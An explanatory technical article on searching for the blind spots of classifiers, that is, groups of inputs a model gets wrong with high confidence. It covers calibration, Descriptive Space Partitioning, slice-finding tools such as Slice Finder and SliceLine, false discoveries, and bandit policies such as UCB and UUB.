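# Guided Search for the Blind Spots of Predictive Models

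## What is a blind spot, and why does the model not reveal it?

A predictive model is a program that has learned from labelled examples to assign labels to new inputs, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email. A blind spot is a group of inputs that share some property and on which the model does much worse than it does overall. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Discovering Blind Spots of Predictive Models*, gave an example that later papers often reuse. Suppose that every dog in the training photographs is black and every cat is white or brown. A classifier can then label every training photograph correctly by colour alone, without using the shape of the ears or muzzle. It may well label white dogs "cat" with high confidence, and nothing in its output distinguishes these errors from its correct answers.

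The paper went online in October 2016, and AAAI, a major AI conference, published it in February 2017 under a new title, *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*. It describes a procedure for finding such errors with a limited number of human checks. To its authors' knowledge, no earlier algorithm did this.

### What the confidence score promises

"Confidence" in the example is a number. Along with each label, a classifier returns a confidence score between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the label is right. Calibration is agreement between these scores and the actual rate of correct predictions. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with a count: of 100 predictions that each carry a score of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration means that this holds at every level, so that

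P(label is correct | score = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

A hospital might send a case to a doctor when the model's confidence score is low and let the software handle the rest, in which case nobody checks the high-confidence errors. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) borrows Donald Rumsfeld's terms to distinguish the two kinds of error. A known unknown is an input that the model gets wrong with low confidence, and an unknown unknown is one that it gets wrong with high confidence. Both terms apply to single inputs, whereas a blind spot is a region of inputs. For example, one white dog labelled "cat" with a confidence of 0.95 is an unknown unknown, and white dogs in general are the blind spot.

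Sometimes a model's scores are too high overall. Guo and colleagues compared a small 5-layer network of an older design with a 110-layer one. The small network's average score closely matched its accuracy, while the large network was more accurate but had scores well above its accuracy. Part of their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the penalty it minimises by pushing the scores up. A simple fix called temperature scaling divides the network's raw outputs by a single constant, fitted on labelled data held back from training. It worked surprisingly well on most of their datasets.

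Calibration does little for the white dogs because it only concerns averages. Suppose the model labels 1,000 photographs "cat" with a score of 0.9. Fifty of them show white dogs, and the model is also wrong on 50 of the other 950. It is right 900 times in 1,000, as the score implies, but wrong about every white dog. An adjustment based only on the score cannot help, because all 1,000 photographs have the same score. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a medical example, in which a predictor is calibrated over the whole population but miscalibrated for patients with a certain medical history, who are too few to affect the overall figure much. In the extreme case, a predictor that returns the average outcome for everybody is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one patient from another.

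A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires a model to be calibrated within each of several groups. Someone has to choose those groups, and there is no guarantee for any other group. Multicalibration also needs much more labelled data than ordinary calibration, which, according to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), needs no more than estimating a simple average does.

Calibration also depends on the input distribution staying the same. The methods that Guo and colleagues tested assume that the data for training, fitting the correction and testing come from one distribution. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that, after temperature scaling, calibration error rose under distribution shift for every model compared.

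Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, ran an experiment close to the cat-and-dog example. They removed the black cats from the training photographs, trained a network on the rest, and corrected its scores with temperature scaling. Over all the photographs that the network called cats, the corrected scores showed very little overconfidence. Their search still found confident errors, mostly dogs with light fur or against a light background.

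### The search problem

If the model's scores do not reveal its errors, finding them requires true labels from another source. Some labels arrive unprompted, since a credit-card customer will eventually complain about a fraudulent charge. But, as Attenberg and colleagues point out, a company whose filter passes a page of hate speech as harmless may never find out. The search therefore relies on an oracle, a person or system that supplies the true label of an input on request. The oracle is usually a person with limited time, so the search has a budget, B, which is the number of labels it may request.

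Lakkaraju and colleagues state the problem as follows. The model M is a black box: it takes an input x and returns a label and a confidence score, and the searcher sees neither its inner workings nor its training data. The system's designer picks a critical class c, the predicted class in which mistakes are costly, and a confidence threshold τ. The search pool consists of all the inputs in some unlabelled collection that M assigns to c with a score above τ. If "cat" is the critical class, a white dog that the model calls a cat is in the pool, and a cat that it calls a dog is not. Each query then has the utility

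u(x) = e(x) − γ · cost(x),

where e(x) is 1 if the oracle's label differs from c and 0 if it agrees. The cost of labelling x lies between 0 and 1, and so does γ, the weight that the user puts on that cost. The task is to pick B inputs from the pool, one after another, so that their utilities add up to as much as possible. Neither e(x) nor the cost is known until the oracle answers, but each choice can draw on all the earlier answers.

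In their experiments they set τ to 0.65, γ to 0.2 and B to a fifth of the pool. Every image cost 1 to label, so finding an error added 0.8 to the utility and querying a correct prediction subtracted 0.2. With the number of queries fixed, maximising utility for images means finding as many errors as possible. For text, the cost grew with the number of words, so finding an error in a short review was worth slightly more than finding one in a long review. The formulation assumes that the oracle is always right, but hired online workers can make mistakes, so the authors suggest collecting several labels for the same input when using them.

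Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, object to this definition because 0.65 is a rather low threshold for high confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on 35% of the predictions it makes with a score of 0.65, so a search could use its whole budget collecting such errors and show only that the model performs as its scores imply. They think the search should look for overconfidence, where errors are more frequent than the scores imply. This seems right, and it is a reason to distinguish unknown unknowns from blind spots. One wrong "cat" at 0.7 is unremarkable, but a kind of photograph on which predictions at 0.9 fail half the time is a defect. The utility above gives the same reward for finding an error of either kind.

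### What guidance depends on

A guided search uses the labels it has already received to decide where to look next. Lakkaraju and colleagues divide the pool into regions of similar inputs and use a bandit algorithm to choose among them. The algorithm balances trying new regions against returning to ones where it has already found errors. Any such search works only if the errors cluster and the features available to it can distinguish the clusters.

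Guided search can find more errors than random checking when the errors are clustered. Suppose a pool of 1,000 inputs is divided into five regions of 200 and contains 100 errors, and a search can check 100 inputs. If each region contains 20 errors, every region has an error rate of 10%, and any order of checking finds about 10 errors. If all 100 errors are in one region, a search that checks 10 inputs in each region will find about 5 errors, all in that region. Checking 50 more inputs there will find about 25 more, for a total of about 30, while random checking would still average 10.

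When errors fall at random, an answer about one input carries no information about any other, so a policy has nothing to learn. The same is true when errors cluster but the search compares inputs by the wrong features. If it sorted the photographs by file size, white dogs would turn up in every group at about the same rate, and the search would again find 10 errors. Colour alone would help only slightly, because it groups white dogs with white cats, which the model labels correctly. The search needs a feature that separates the two, even though the model itself does not use one. Lakkaraju and colleagues tie the need for assumptions to the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, according to which all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A method can beat blind search only where the problem has a structure that the method exploits.

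Attenberg and colleagues have some direct evidence that a classifier's errors cluster. They paid people to find web pages that a classifier got confidently wrong, then trained a new model on those pages. The new model learned to sort them well, which would be hard to explain if the errors were unrelated. But a person who has found one kind of page that fools a classifier will probably look for more of the same, so some of the clustering may come from the searchers. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* makes the stronger general claim that models with high overall accuracy often make systematic errors on groups of inputs that share a characteristic, such as photographs of vintage cars.

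The experiments by Lakkaraju and colleagues cannot settle this question, because in three of their four datasets they created the errors by removing whole subgroups from the training data. In the fourth, they trained the model on electronics reviews and tested it on book reviews. The abstract of the published version makes a more careful claim than the first version's, limiting the problem to errors that arise from systematic biases in the training data.

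### Why older methods look elsewhere

Active learning chooses which examples people should label while a model is still in training, to get an accurate model from few labels. Its most common form, uncertainty sampling, picks the inputs with the lowest confidence scores. Using it to find unknown unknowns means looking, in the words of Attenberg and colleagues, "exactly where we don't want to look". In *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, Aroyo and Paritosh (2021) explain that a person checks a photograph when the system is unsure whether it shows a cat, but nobody checks it when the system is certain.

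Scores above the threshold still give some information about where errors lie, so Lakkaraju and colleagues go too far in saying that scores are typically uninformative about unknown unknowns. *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* (Bansal and Weld, 2018) rebuilt the four datasets and compared two versions of its own search. One started by assuming that every input in the pool was equally likely to be wrong, and the other by assuming that inputs with lower scores were more likely to be wrong. The second did better on all four datasets. However, the score does not help find a group of white dogs scored at 0.99.

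Outlier detection, or out-of-distribution detection, looks for inputs that are unlike the training data, such as the white dog in the example. But many detectors measure likeness with the model's own features, and a model that has learned only colour places the white dog among the cats. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a similar case in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect photographs of dogs by how far their features lay from those of the training images. The detector scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped heavily. They also tested detectors based on the model's uncertainty across 14 image networks. With the cut-off set to accept 95% of familiar images, these detectors accepted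 more than 60% of the foreign ones on average. Larger models trained on more data reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

Even a perfect outlier detector would not solve the problem, because a model can misclassify familiar inputs and classify unfamiliar ones correctly. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated such a detector by telling it which images were foreign, then counted how many of the model's errors it caught. When the foreign images belonged to classes the model had never seen, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in over half of the experiments. The missed errors were on ordinary test images, which a perfect outlier detector accepts by design. The detector did worse with altered versions of familiar images, and it also rejected correct predictions. In one example, moderate brightening lowered a network's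 accuracy from about 94% to 80%, so a detector that rejects all the brightened images discards four correct answers for every error it stops.

Outlier detection also needs the training data, or a model built from it, to define what counts as familiar. Someone who rents a classifier as a web service usually has neither.

### Before or after deployment

The method needs a model that returns labels and scores, an oracle, and a pool that resembles the inputs expected in use. The model does not have to be deployed, although Lakkaraju and colleagues often write of models that are "already deployed" and contrast their aim with active learning partly on that basis. Bansal and Weld describe the pool as a sample of the queries the classifier will face, and have in mind a user who wants to know the limits of a classifier that someone else built. Bennette and colleagues imagine a physician who checks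 a diagnostic tool before relying on it.

After deployment, the pool can come from the inputs the system receives. Before deployment, someone has to build it by guessing what those inputs will be. If the guess leaves out white dogs, no policy for choosing queries will find them.

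## How can inputs be divided so that errors gather in a few regions?

Lakkaraju and colleagues divide the search pool into regions before they ask the oracle for any labels. Their procedure, Descriptive Space Partitioning (DSP), groups inputs with similar features and similar confidence scores. They reason that the model probably handles such inputs in the same way, so if it gets one wrong, it is likely to get the others wrong too. Each region also has a short description, such as "white fur and long muzzle", which may help people understand the errors.

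This reasoning has a gap, because a model that classifies by colour also treats white dogs and white cats alike. DSP can separate them only if its features capture a difference that the model ignores.

### How the partitioning works

The first step is to list candidate patterns. A pattern is a combination of conditions, each with a feature, an operator and a value, such as "muzzle = long" or "age > 5". It covers every input that meets all its conditions. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest finding patterns with Apriori, a standard algorithm. Apriori lists the single conditions that enough inputs meet, joins them into pairs, keeps the pairs that enough inputs meet, and repeats this for longer combinations. Adding a condition never makes a pattern cover more inputs, so Apriori can skip most combinations.

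Next, each pattern q receives a weight, where lower is better. The weight depends on five quantities:

- g₁ is the distance from an input's features to the average features of the pattern, added up over all the inputs that q covers.
- g₂ is the distance from an input's features to the average features of every other candidate pattern, added up over the same inputs.
- g₃ is the same as g₁, but for confidence scores.
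- g₄ is the same as g₂, but for confidence scores.
- g₅ is the number of conditions in q.

The weight combines them as

w(q) = λ₁g₁(q) − λ₂g₂(q) + λ₃g₃(q) − λ₄g₄(q) + λ₅g₅(q),

where the λs set how much each quantity matters. Small values of g₁ and g₃ mean that the inputs in the pattern resemble each other. Large values of g₂ and g₄ mean that they differ from the inputs in other patterns, which is why these two terms have minus signs. The last term favours short descriptions.

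DSP then looks for the set of patterns that covers the whole pool with the smallest total weight. This is a weighted set cover problem, and no known algorithm solves all large cases of it quickly. DSP therefore chooses patterns greedily, repeatedly adding the one that covers the most new inputs per unit of weight until every input is covered. If several chosen patterns cover the same input, DSP assigns the input to the pattern whose average is closest to it.

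For a small example, take six photographs that a model has labelled "cat". Photographs 1 and 2 show white dogs and have a score of 0.9. Photographs 3 and 4 show white cats, 5 and 6 show brown cats, and all four have a score of 0.8. The dogs have long muzzles and the cats short ones. Write each feature as 0 or 1, measure distance by adding up the differences, and set λ₁, λ₃ and λ₅ to 1 and the other two to 0. With four candidate patterns, the weights are:

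| Pattern | Covers | g₁ | g₃ | g₅ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| muzzle = long | 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| muzzle = short | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| fur = white | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 3.2 |
| fur = brown | 5, 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

"Muzzle = long" and "fur = brown" both start with a ratio of 2/1 = 2, compared with 4/3 for "muzzle = short" and 4/3.2 for "fur = white". The rule adds both, one after the other, which leaves photographs 3 and 4 uncovered. "Muzzle = short" now has a ratio of 2/3 and "fur = white" has 2/3.2, so the rule adds "muzzle = short". Two patterns now cover the brown cats, and they go to "fur = brown" because its average matches them exactly. The three regions are therefore white dogs, white cats and brown cats, and both errors are among the white dogs.

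The greedy rule did not find the best solution here. Its three patterns have a total weight of 5, while "muzzle = long" and "muzzle = short" together cover everything with a total weight of 4.

### Does the ln N guarantee hold?

Lakkaraju and colleagues state that the greedy rule gives a "ln N approximation", where N is the number of inputs in the pool, which would mean that its total weight is never more than about ln N times the smallest possible total. The guarantee is a known result for set cover with positive weights. If the best solution has total weight C, then when k inputs remain uncovered, its patterns can cover them with a total weight of at most C, so at least one of those patterns has a weight of C/k or less per newly covered input. The greedy rule picks the pattern with the lowest weight per newly covered input, so that weight is also at most C/k. Adding up these weights as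 k falls from N to 1 gives at most C × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N), and the sum in brackets is roughly ln N. For six inputs the sum is 2.45, and the greedy total above was 1.25 times the smallest possible.

This argument fails if weights can be negative, as they can in DSP because it subtracts two of the terms. Part of the best solution can then have a larger total weight than the whole, so C is no longer an upper limit on the weight needed to cover what remains. In the example, g₂ is 8 for "muzzle = long" and "fur = brown" and 12 for the other two patterns. Setting λ₂ to 1 makes the weights −7, −9, −8.8 and −7. Each pattern now lowers the total, so choosing all four minimizes it, and the objective no longer favors a few good regions. The greedy rule also fails, because dividing by a negative number reverses the order. Of two patterns with the same negative weight, it picks the one that covers fewer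 new inputs. A pattern that covers nothing new has a ratio of 0, so the rule ranks it above any negative-weight pattern that does cover new inputs.

A small enough λ₂ avoids the problem. In the example, any value below 1/8 keeps all four weights positive. But g₂ adds up the distances to every other candidate pattern, so it grows with the number of candidates, and Apriori can return a very large number. Lakkaraju and colleagues choose the λs that give the lowest value of the objective on 5% of the test inputs assigned to the critical class. Raising λ₂ or λ₄ always lowers that value, so without limits on them, the tuning tends to produce negative weights. The paper gives no condition that would keep the weights positive, so its guarantee does not hold in general.

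This matters less for finding blind spots than it might seem. DSP has no labels, so its objective contains no information about errors, and even a perfect solution could spread them evenly across regions. Experiments are needed to show whether the errors gather in a few regions.

### The four test beds

Lakkaraju and colleagues built four test beds, each with a model that they expected to make confident errors:

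| Test bed | Data | Critical class | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 10,000 sentences from film reviews | positive | training half lacks some randomly chosen subgroups of negative sentences |
| Subjectivity | 10,000 subjective and objective sentences from the film site Rotten Tomatoes | objective | training half lacks some subgroups, as above |
| Amazon | 50,000 reviews of electronics and books | positive | model learns from electronics reviews and then classifies book reviews |
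| Images | 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs | cat | training half has only black dogs and only cats that are not black |

For text, the features record which words occur in each sentence or review, but not their order. For images, they record which super-pixels, or small patches, are present in each photograph. The super-pixels come from an early layer of Inception, a neural network that Google had already trained on other images. A pattern is a combination of words or patches. The main results are for decision trees, simple models that classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions about its features.

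Bansal and Weld had to build their own versions of the test beds because the original authors had released neither code nor data. For the first two, they trained a decision tree and removed all the training sentences in one randomly chosen leaf, a group of sentences with the same answers to the tree's questions. For the images, they removed only black cats and made "dog" the critical class. Crowd workers rated how black each animal was from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as black. The workers agreed closely, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.92 on a sample of 100 images, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, Bansal and Weld grouped the inputs with a simpler clustering method instead of DSP, so their experiments do not independently test DSP.

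### Measuring whether errors gather

To measure how concentrated the errors are, Lakkaraju and colleagues use entropy. They count the unknown unknowns in each region, using true labels that the search itself does not have, and divide by the total. If pᵢ is the share in region i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Lower entropy means that fewer regions contain most of the errors. If four regions contain 80, 10, 5 and 5 errors, the entropy is 0.258 + 0.332 + 0.216 + 0.216, or about 1.02 bits. An even split of 25 errors each gives 2 bits, and putting all 100 in one region gives 0 bits.

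DSP had lower entropy on all four test beds than three versions of k-means, a common method that divides data into k clusters by assigning each input to the nearest cluster average. One version used only the features, another used only the confidence scores, and the third clustered by score first and then by features. The versions that used only features or only scores did much worse, which supports using both.

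Entropy can mislead, however, because it ignores how many inputs each region contains. Suppose the pool has 1,000 inputs and the four regions in the example contain 250 each. Their error rates are then 32%, 4%, 2% and 2%, and a search that finds the first region will do well. But if the regions contain 800, 100, 50 and 50 inputs, every region has an error rate of 10% and the division is useless, although the entropy is still 1.02 bits. Putting the whole pool into one region gives the best possible entropy, 0, without dividing anything. Entropy can also give a good division a poor score. If the 100 errors fill ten regions of ten inputs each, those regions have an error rate of 100%, but the entropy is 3.3 bits.

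The comparison with k-means is therefore weak evidence on its own, since DSP could get lower entropy just by producing one very large region. The published version of the paper also compares DSP with random partitions whose regions have the same sizes, and DSP's entropy was 32 to 37% lower. Region sizes cannot explain that difference, so DSP did gather errors. For comparison, if four regions of equal size held 70, 10, 10 and 10% of the errors, entropy would be about 32% lower than if the errors were spread evenly. A search could use a difference of this size, although many errors would remain outside the main region.

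In the image test bed, one region consisted of white chihuahuas, another of white cats and a third of brown dogs. This is also encouraging, because it shows that the super-pixels could separate white dogs from white cats even though the model confused them.

These test beds may suit DSP unusually well, because most of them have whole groups missing from the training data. Decision trees may help too, because each leaf corresponds to a combination of conditions, which is the kind of region DSP can describe. Errors with less regular causes might be harder to gather in a few regions.

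### Searching labelled tables

If true labels are already available for a large dataset, a program can search directly for combinations of features where the model does badly, without assuming that similar inputs share errors. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes such a program, called Slice Finder. It works on tables with one row per example and one column per feature, and it needs the true label of every row. The 2017 method suits a different situation, where there are no labels at the start and someone must pay for each one.

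A slice here is a set of rows that meet a few conditions, such as "country = Germany and gender = male". Slice Finder compares the model's average loss on the slice with its average loss on all other rows. The loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the true label. The program then calculates an effect size,

φ = √2 × (loss on slice − loss on other rows) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²),

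where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the losses in the two groups. An effect size of 1 means that the averages differ by one standard deviation, and by a common rule of thumb 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

One of their examples is a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its average loss is 0.41 for men and 0.22 for women, compared with 0.45 for people in professional occupations and about 0.33 for people outside them. Men have a lower average loss than professionals but a larger effect size, 0.28 against 0.18, because the gap between men and women is wider.

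Slice Finder also requires the difference to pass Welch's t-test, a significance test suited to groups of different sizes and variances. The test guards against large effect sizes that can arise by chance in a tiny slice, while the effect size requirement filters out trivial differences, which can be statistically significant in a big table.

Slice Finder first searches slices defined by one condition, then two, three and so on. At each level, it reports the slices that pass both checks, preferring larger ones, and adds another condition only to those that fail. A second version trains a decision tree to separate the model's errors from its correct predictions. Either version can be faster, depending on how many slices the user asks for and how common problematic slices are. However, the tree cannot return overlapping slices.

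On the census data, the top slice was married people, with 14,065 of the 30,000 rows and an effect size of 0.58. Husbands and wives followed as separate slices, although they are largely the same people as in the first. The married slice is probably not a blind spot in a useful sense, because married people's incomes may be harder to predict and the loss also counts cases in which the model's low confidence was justified. Lakkaraju and colleagues partly avoid this problem by searching only among confident predictions.

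Chung and colleagues also tried k-means, which groups inputs by similarity alone. On the census data and a set of credit card transactions, the clusters had effect sizes around 0, and some were negative, so similar rows did not share errors to any useful degree. Other methods that rely only on similarity could also fail for this reason. DSP uses confidence scores as well as features, and its test beds contained planted blind spots, so the two results are compatible, but they suggest that DSP's success may not carry over to ordinary errors in ordinary data.

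### SliceLine and exact search

Once Slice Finder reports married people, it does not look at narrower groups among them, where the model may do far worse. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, make this criticism and replace the two checks with a single score. For a table with n rows and a slice S with |S| rows, the score is

α × (error rate of S / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (n/|S| − 1).

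The first part raises the score for a high error rate, the second lowers it for a small slice, and α sets the balance between them. For example, suppose a table has 1,000 rows with 100 errors, and a slice has 50 rows with 25 errors. The slice has five times the overall error rate and a twentieth of the rows. With α at 0.95, the value used in most of the experiments, its score is 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 19 = 2.85.

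SliceLine reports only slices that score above 0, which is the score of the whole table. A slice cannot contain more than all of the errors, so its error rate is at most n/|S| times the overall rate. At α = 0.5, the penalty is therefore always at least as large as the reward, and SliceLine can never report a slice. Sagadeeva and Boehm nevertheless describe this setting as balanced and list it as a default. Only values above 0.5 can produce a positive score.

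The number of possible slices grows exponentially with the number of features, so checking each one is usually impossible. SliceLine rules out most of them using the same idea as Apriori, that adding a condition to a slice can remove rows and errors but never add any. By default, a slice must contain at least 32 rows, or 1% of the table if that is more. Suppose that in the table above a slice has 60 rows and 3 errors. Any slice within it that meets the minimum has at most 3 errors among at least 32 rows, an error rate of no more than 9.4%. This is below the overall rate of 10%, so none of these slices can score above 0, and SliceLine skips them. It also skips slices that cannot beat the best ones found so far.

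The search is certain to find the highest-scoring slices if it runs to the end. On the census data, it never took more than 68 seconds. For an advertising dataset with 192 million rows, Sagadeeva and Boehm limited the search to six conditions per slice, and it finished in under 45 minutes. Only 209 of the more than 75 million single conditions in that dataset covered enough rows.

Later work has extended this kind of search. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) applies SliceLine to image models by describing each image in a table of readable properties, such as a person's gender and how much of the person is hidden. *Divisi* (2025) gives up some exactness for speed, so analysts can change what they are looking for and search again.

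### False discoveries

A program that examines thousands of slices will find some with high error rates by chance. Chung and colleagues calculate that if a test wrongly flags a harmless slice 5% of the time, the probability of at least one false alarm in eight independent tests is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. For 100 tests it is over 99%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With many tests, this becomes so strict that real problems go unreported. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false findings among all findings. Both need the number of tests in advance, but nobody knows beforehand how many slices Slice Finder will examine. It therefore uses alpha-investing, which starts with an allowance for false alarms, uses up some of it on each test and regains some with each discovery. However, Chung and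 colleagues left out the significance tests in most of their experiments, including the one that produced the slice of married people. In that experiment, two of the decision tree's slices had only five and seven rows.

Sagadeeva and Boehm think that false discoveries are unlikely with SliceLine because it sets a minimum slice size and reports only a few slices, which people then inspect. More recent results from Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, give reason to doubt this. They ran SliceLine on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to questions from two public benchmarks. On 115 questions from LongBench v2, a test of understanding long texts, the model was wrong 51% of the time. SliceLine found a group, defined by three properties, in which the model was wrong 93% of the time.

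A stricter procedure then tested single properties, such as text length, by looking for differences in error rate on one part of the data and checking them on the rest. On LongBench v2, 20 of 34 properties showed a difference of at least 10 percentage points in the first part. Only one of the 20 was clearly distinguishable from what random shuffling produces. Its difference was 36 points in the first part but only 5 in the second. No property passed the full procedure on either benchmark.

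This does not show that SliceLine's groups were false, since the authors tested single properties, not SliceLine's combinations. The samples were also small, and in simulations with samples of this size, the procedure confirmed a real 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. But the fall from 36 points to 5 shows how far a difference can shrink on new data when it was chosen for being large.

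The usual remedy is to find slices on one part of the data and test them on another. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) builds this into the search. It compares each slice with 1,000 random subsets of the validation data with the same size and mix of true labels, then corrects for the number of slices. The correction remains valid when the tests depend on each other, as they do when slices overlap. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for analysing models on subgroups, warns against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results, because a pattern selected from the results is then tested as if it had been predicted. In medicine, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each subgroup with all other patients and applies a Bonferroni correction.

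DSP is less exposed to this problem because it fixes its regions before any labels arrive, so it cannot shape them around chance errors. But the problem returns when someone picks the region with the highest observed error rate. Suppose a pool has 20 regions, all with a true error rate of 10%, and a search checks ten inputs in each. The probability that at least one region shows three or more errors is about 77%. That region would appear to have an error rate of 30% or more, and someone would have to label more inputs from it to find out that it is no worse than the others.

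## Which region should be checked next?

Once the pool is divided, the search has to use labels to find out where the errors are, and every label used in a region with few errors leaves one fewer for a region with many. Lakkaraju and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler with a limited number of coins faces a row of machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. Playing only the machine that has paid best so far risks missing a better one, while playing all of them equally wastes coins on the bad ones.

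Here each region is an arm. To pull an arm, the search draws a random input from the region, asks the oracle for its label and collects the utility. It then removes the input from the region, because labeling it again would add nothing. The examples below ignore the cost of labels, so an error counts as 1 and a correct prediction as 0.

A greedy policy always pulls the region with the best average so far, so it can easily miss a region with many errors. If the model is wrong on 40% of the inputs in a region, the first pull there has a 60% chance of finding a correct prediction, after which the policy may never pull that region again.

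### The upper-confidence rule

A standard remedy called UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", adds a bonus for uncertainty. Each region's score is

average utility so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of pulls so far in all regions and n is the number in this region. The search pulls every region once and from then on picks the region with the highest score. Suppose it has made 20 pulls in three regions:

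| Region | Pulls | Errors found | Average | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 1.27 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.73 | 1.73 |

The search pulls from C next, even though it has found no errors there, because two pulls are too few to judge a region. If C yields two more correct predictions, its score falls to 1.24 and the search returns to A, whose score by then is 1.29.

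This exploration uses up part of the budget. If two large regions have error rates of 50% and 10%, UCB makes roughly 17 of the first 100 pulls in the region with the 10% rate. Having more regions also leaves fewer pulls after the opening round. With a budget of 200 labels and 150 regions, only 50 pulls remain.

### What happens as a region empties

UCB assumes that each arm's average reward stays constant. But each error found in a region leaves one fewer to find there, so Lakkaraju and colleagues consider discounted UCB, a variant from Garivier and Moulines that gives recent results more weight. At time t, a result from time j has the weight δ^(t − j), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, the latest result counts fully, the one before it counts half, and the one before that a quarter. Discounted UCB uses these weights to average a region's results, and replaces the region's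 number of pulls, n, with the sum of the weights.

Results lose weight with every pull, even if the pull is in another region. After ten pulls elsewhere, a result has only about a thousandth of its original weight at δ = 0.5, and the region's bonus grows accordingly, although nothing in the region has changed. The authors' own algorithm, Bandit for Unknown Unknowns (UUB), avoids this by using the weight

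inputs left in the region at time t / inputs left in the region at time j.

This weight falls only when the search pulls the same region again, and nobody has to choose a constant.

For example, take a region of 10 inputs, of which 6 are errors. Five pulls give these results:

| Pull | Answer | Inputs left after the pull | Weight after all five pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | error | 9 | 5/9 = 0.56 |
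| 2 | error | 8 | 5/8 = 0.63 |
| 3 | error | 7 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| 4 | error | 6 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| 5 | correct | 5 | 5/5 = 1 |

The plain average is 4/5, or 0.80. The errors have a total weight of 2.73 out of 3.73, so UUB's weighted average is 0.73. But only 2 of the 5 remaining inputs are errors, a rate of 0.40.

UUB's estimate is closer to the truth than the plain average, but only because the correct prediction happened to come last. If it had come first, the weighted average would have been 0.85, even with the same five inputs left. Since the search draws at random, we can't learn anything about the remaining inputs from the order of the answers. The yield also doesn't tend to fall over time, because before any answers arrive, the fifth pull has the same 60% chance of finding an error as the first.

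The number of errors left depends on how many there were at the start, which is unknown during the search. Someone who initially considers every number from 0 to 10 equally likely should, after four errors and one correct prediction, expect 5/7 (71%) of the remaining inputs to be errors. The true figure is lower because the first five pulls happened to find an unusually large share of the errors, and no weighting of the five answers could reveal that. The authors are right that the yield changes as a region empties, but giving recent answers more weight does not measure the change.

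The weights also affect the bonus. In the example, UUB counts the five pulls as 3.73, which makes the region's bonus about 16% larger than a plain count would. After nine pulls it would count them as 2.83, and the bonus would be 78% larger. This makes UUB more likely to return to nearly empty regions. In a large region with a fifth of its inputs labelled, all the weights lie between 0.8 and 1, so UUB behaves much like ordinary UCB.

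In the image test bed, UUB pulled the region of white chihuahuas often at first and rarely later because, according to Lakkaraju and colleagues, it had found all the errors there. With random draws, the last error in a region usually turns up only when few inputs remain. In a region of 10 inputs with 6 errors, for example, it turns up at pull 9.4 on average. UUB kept returning to the brown dogs and seldom pulled the white cats, which the model had seen in training and mostly labelled correctly.

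### Comparing policies on the same regions

Researchers usually compare bandit policies by cumulative regret, which is the total utility of an ideal policy minus the total utility of the policy under test. The ideal policy always checks the region with the highest expected utility. If every label costs the same, the costs cancel out and regret is how many fewer errors the tested policy finds than the ideal one. In the earlier example of five regions of 200 inputs, with all 100 errors in one region, an ideal policy would make all 100 checks in that region and find about 50 errors. The search that tried every region first found about 30, so its regret is about 20. Random checking found about 10, for a regret of about 40.

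If all regions have the same error rate, every policy has an expected regret of zero, even one that picks regions at random. Low regret therefore does not mean that a search found many errors.

Lakkaraju and colleagues gave every policy the same DSP regions. They kept the threshold, budget and cost weight described earlier, and averaged UUB's results over 100 runs. Its rivals were:

- a random choice of region
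- the greedy policy
- ε-greedy, which is greedy apart from occasional random pulls
- ordinary UCB
- UCB_f, a variant for slowly changing rewards
- a sliding-window policy, which counts only recent pulls
- discounted UCB with δ at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

UUB had the lowest regret on the images and on both sets of film sentences. On the Amazon reviews, discounted UCB with δ = 0.5 did slightly better. According to the paper, discounted UCB is sensitive to the choice of δ, a setting UUB doesn't have.

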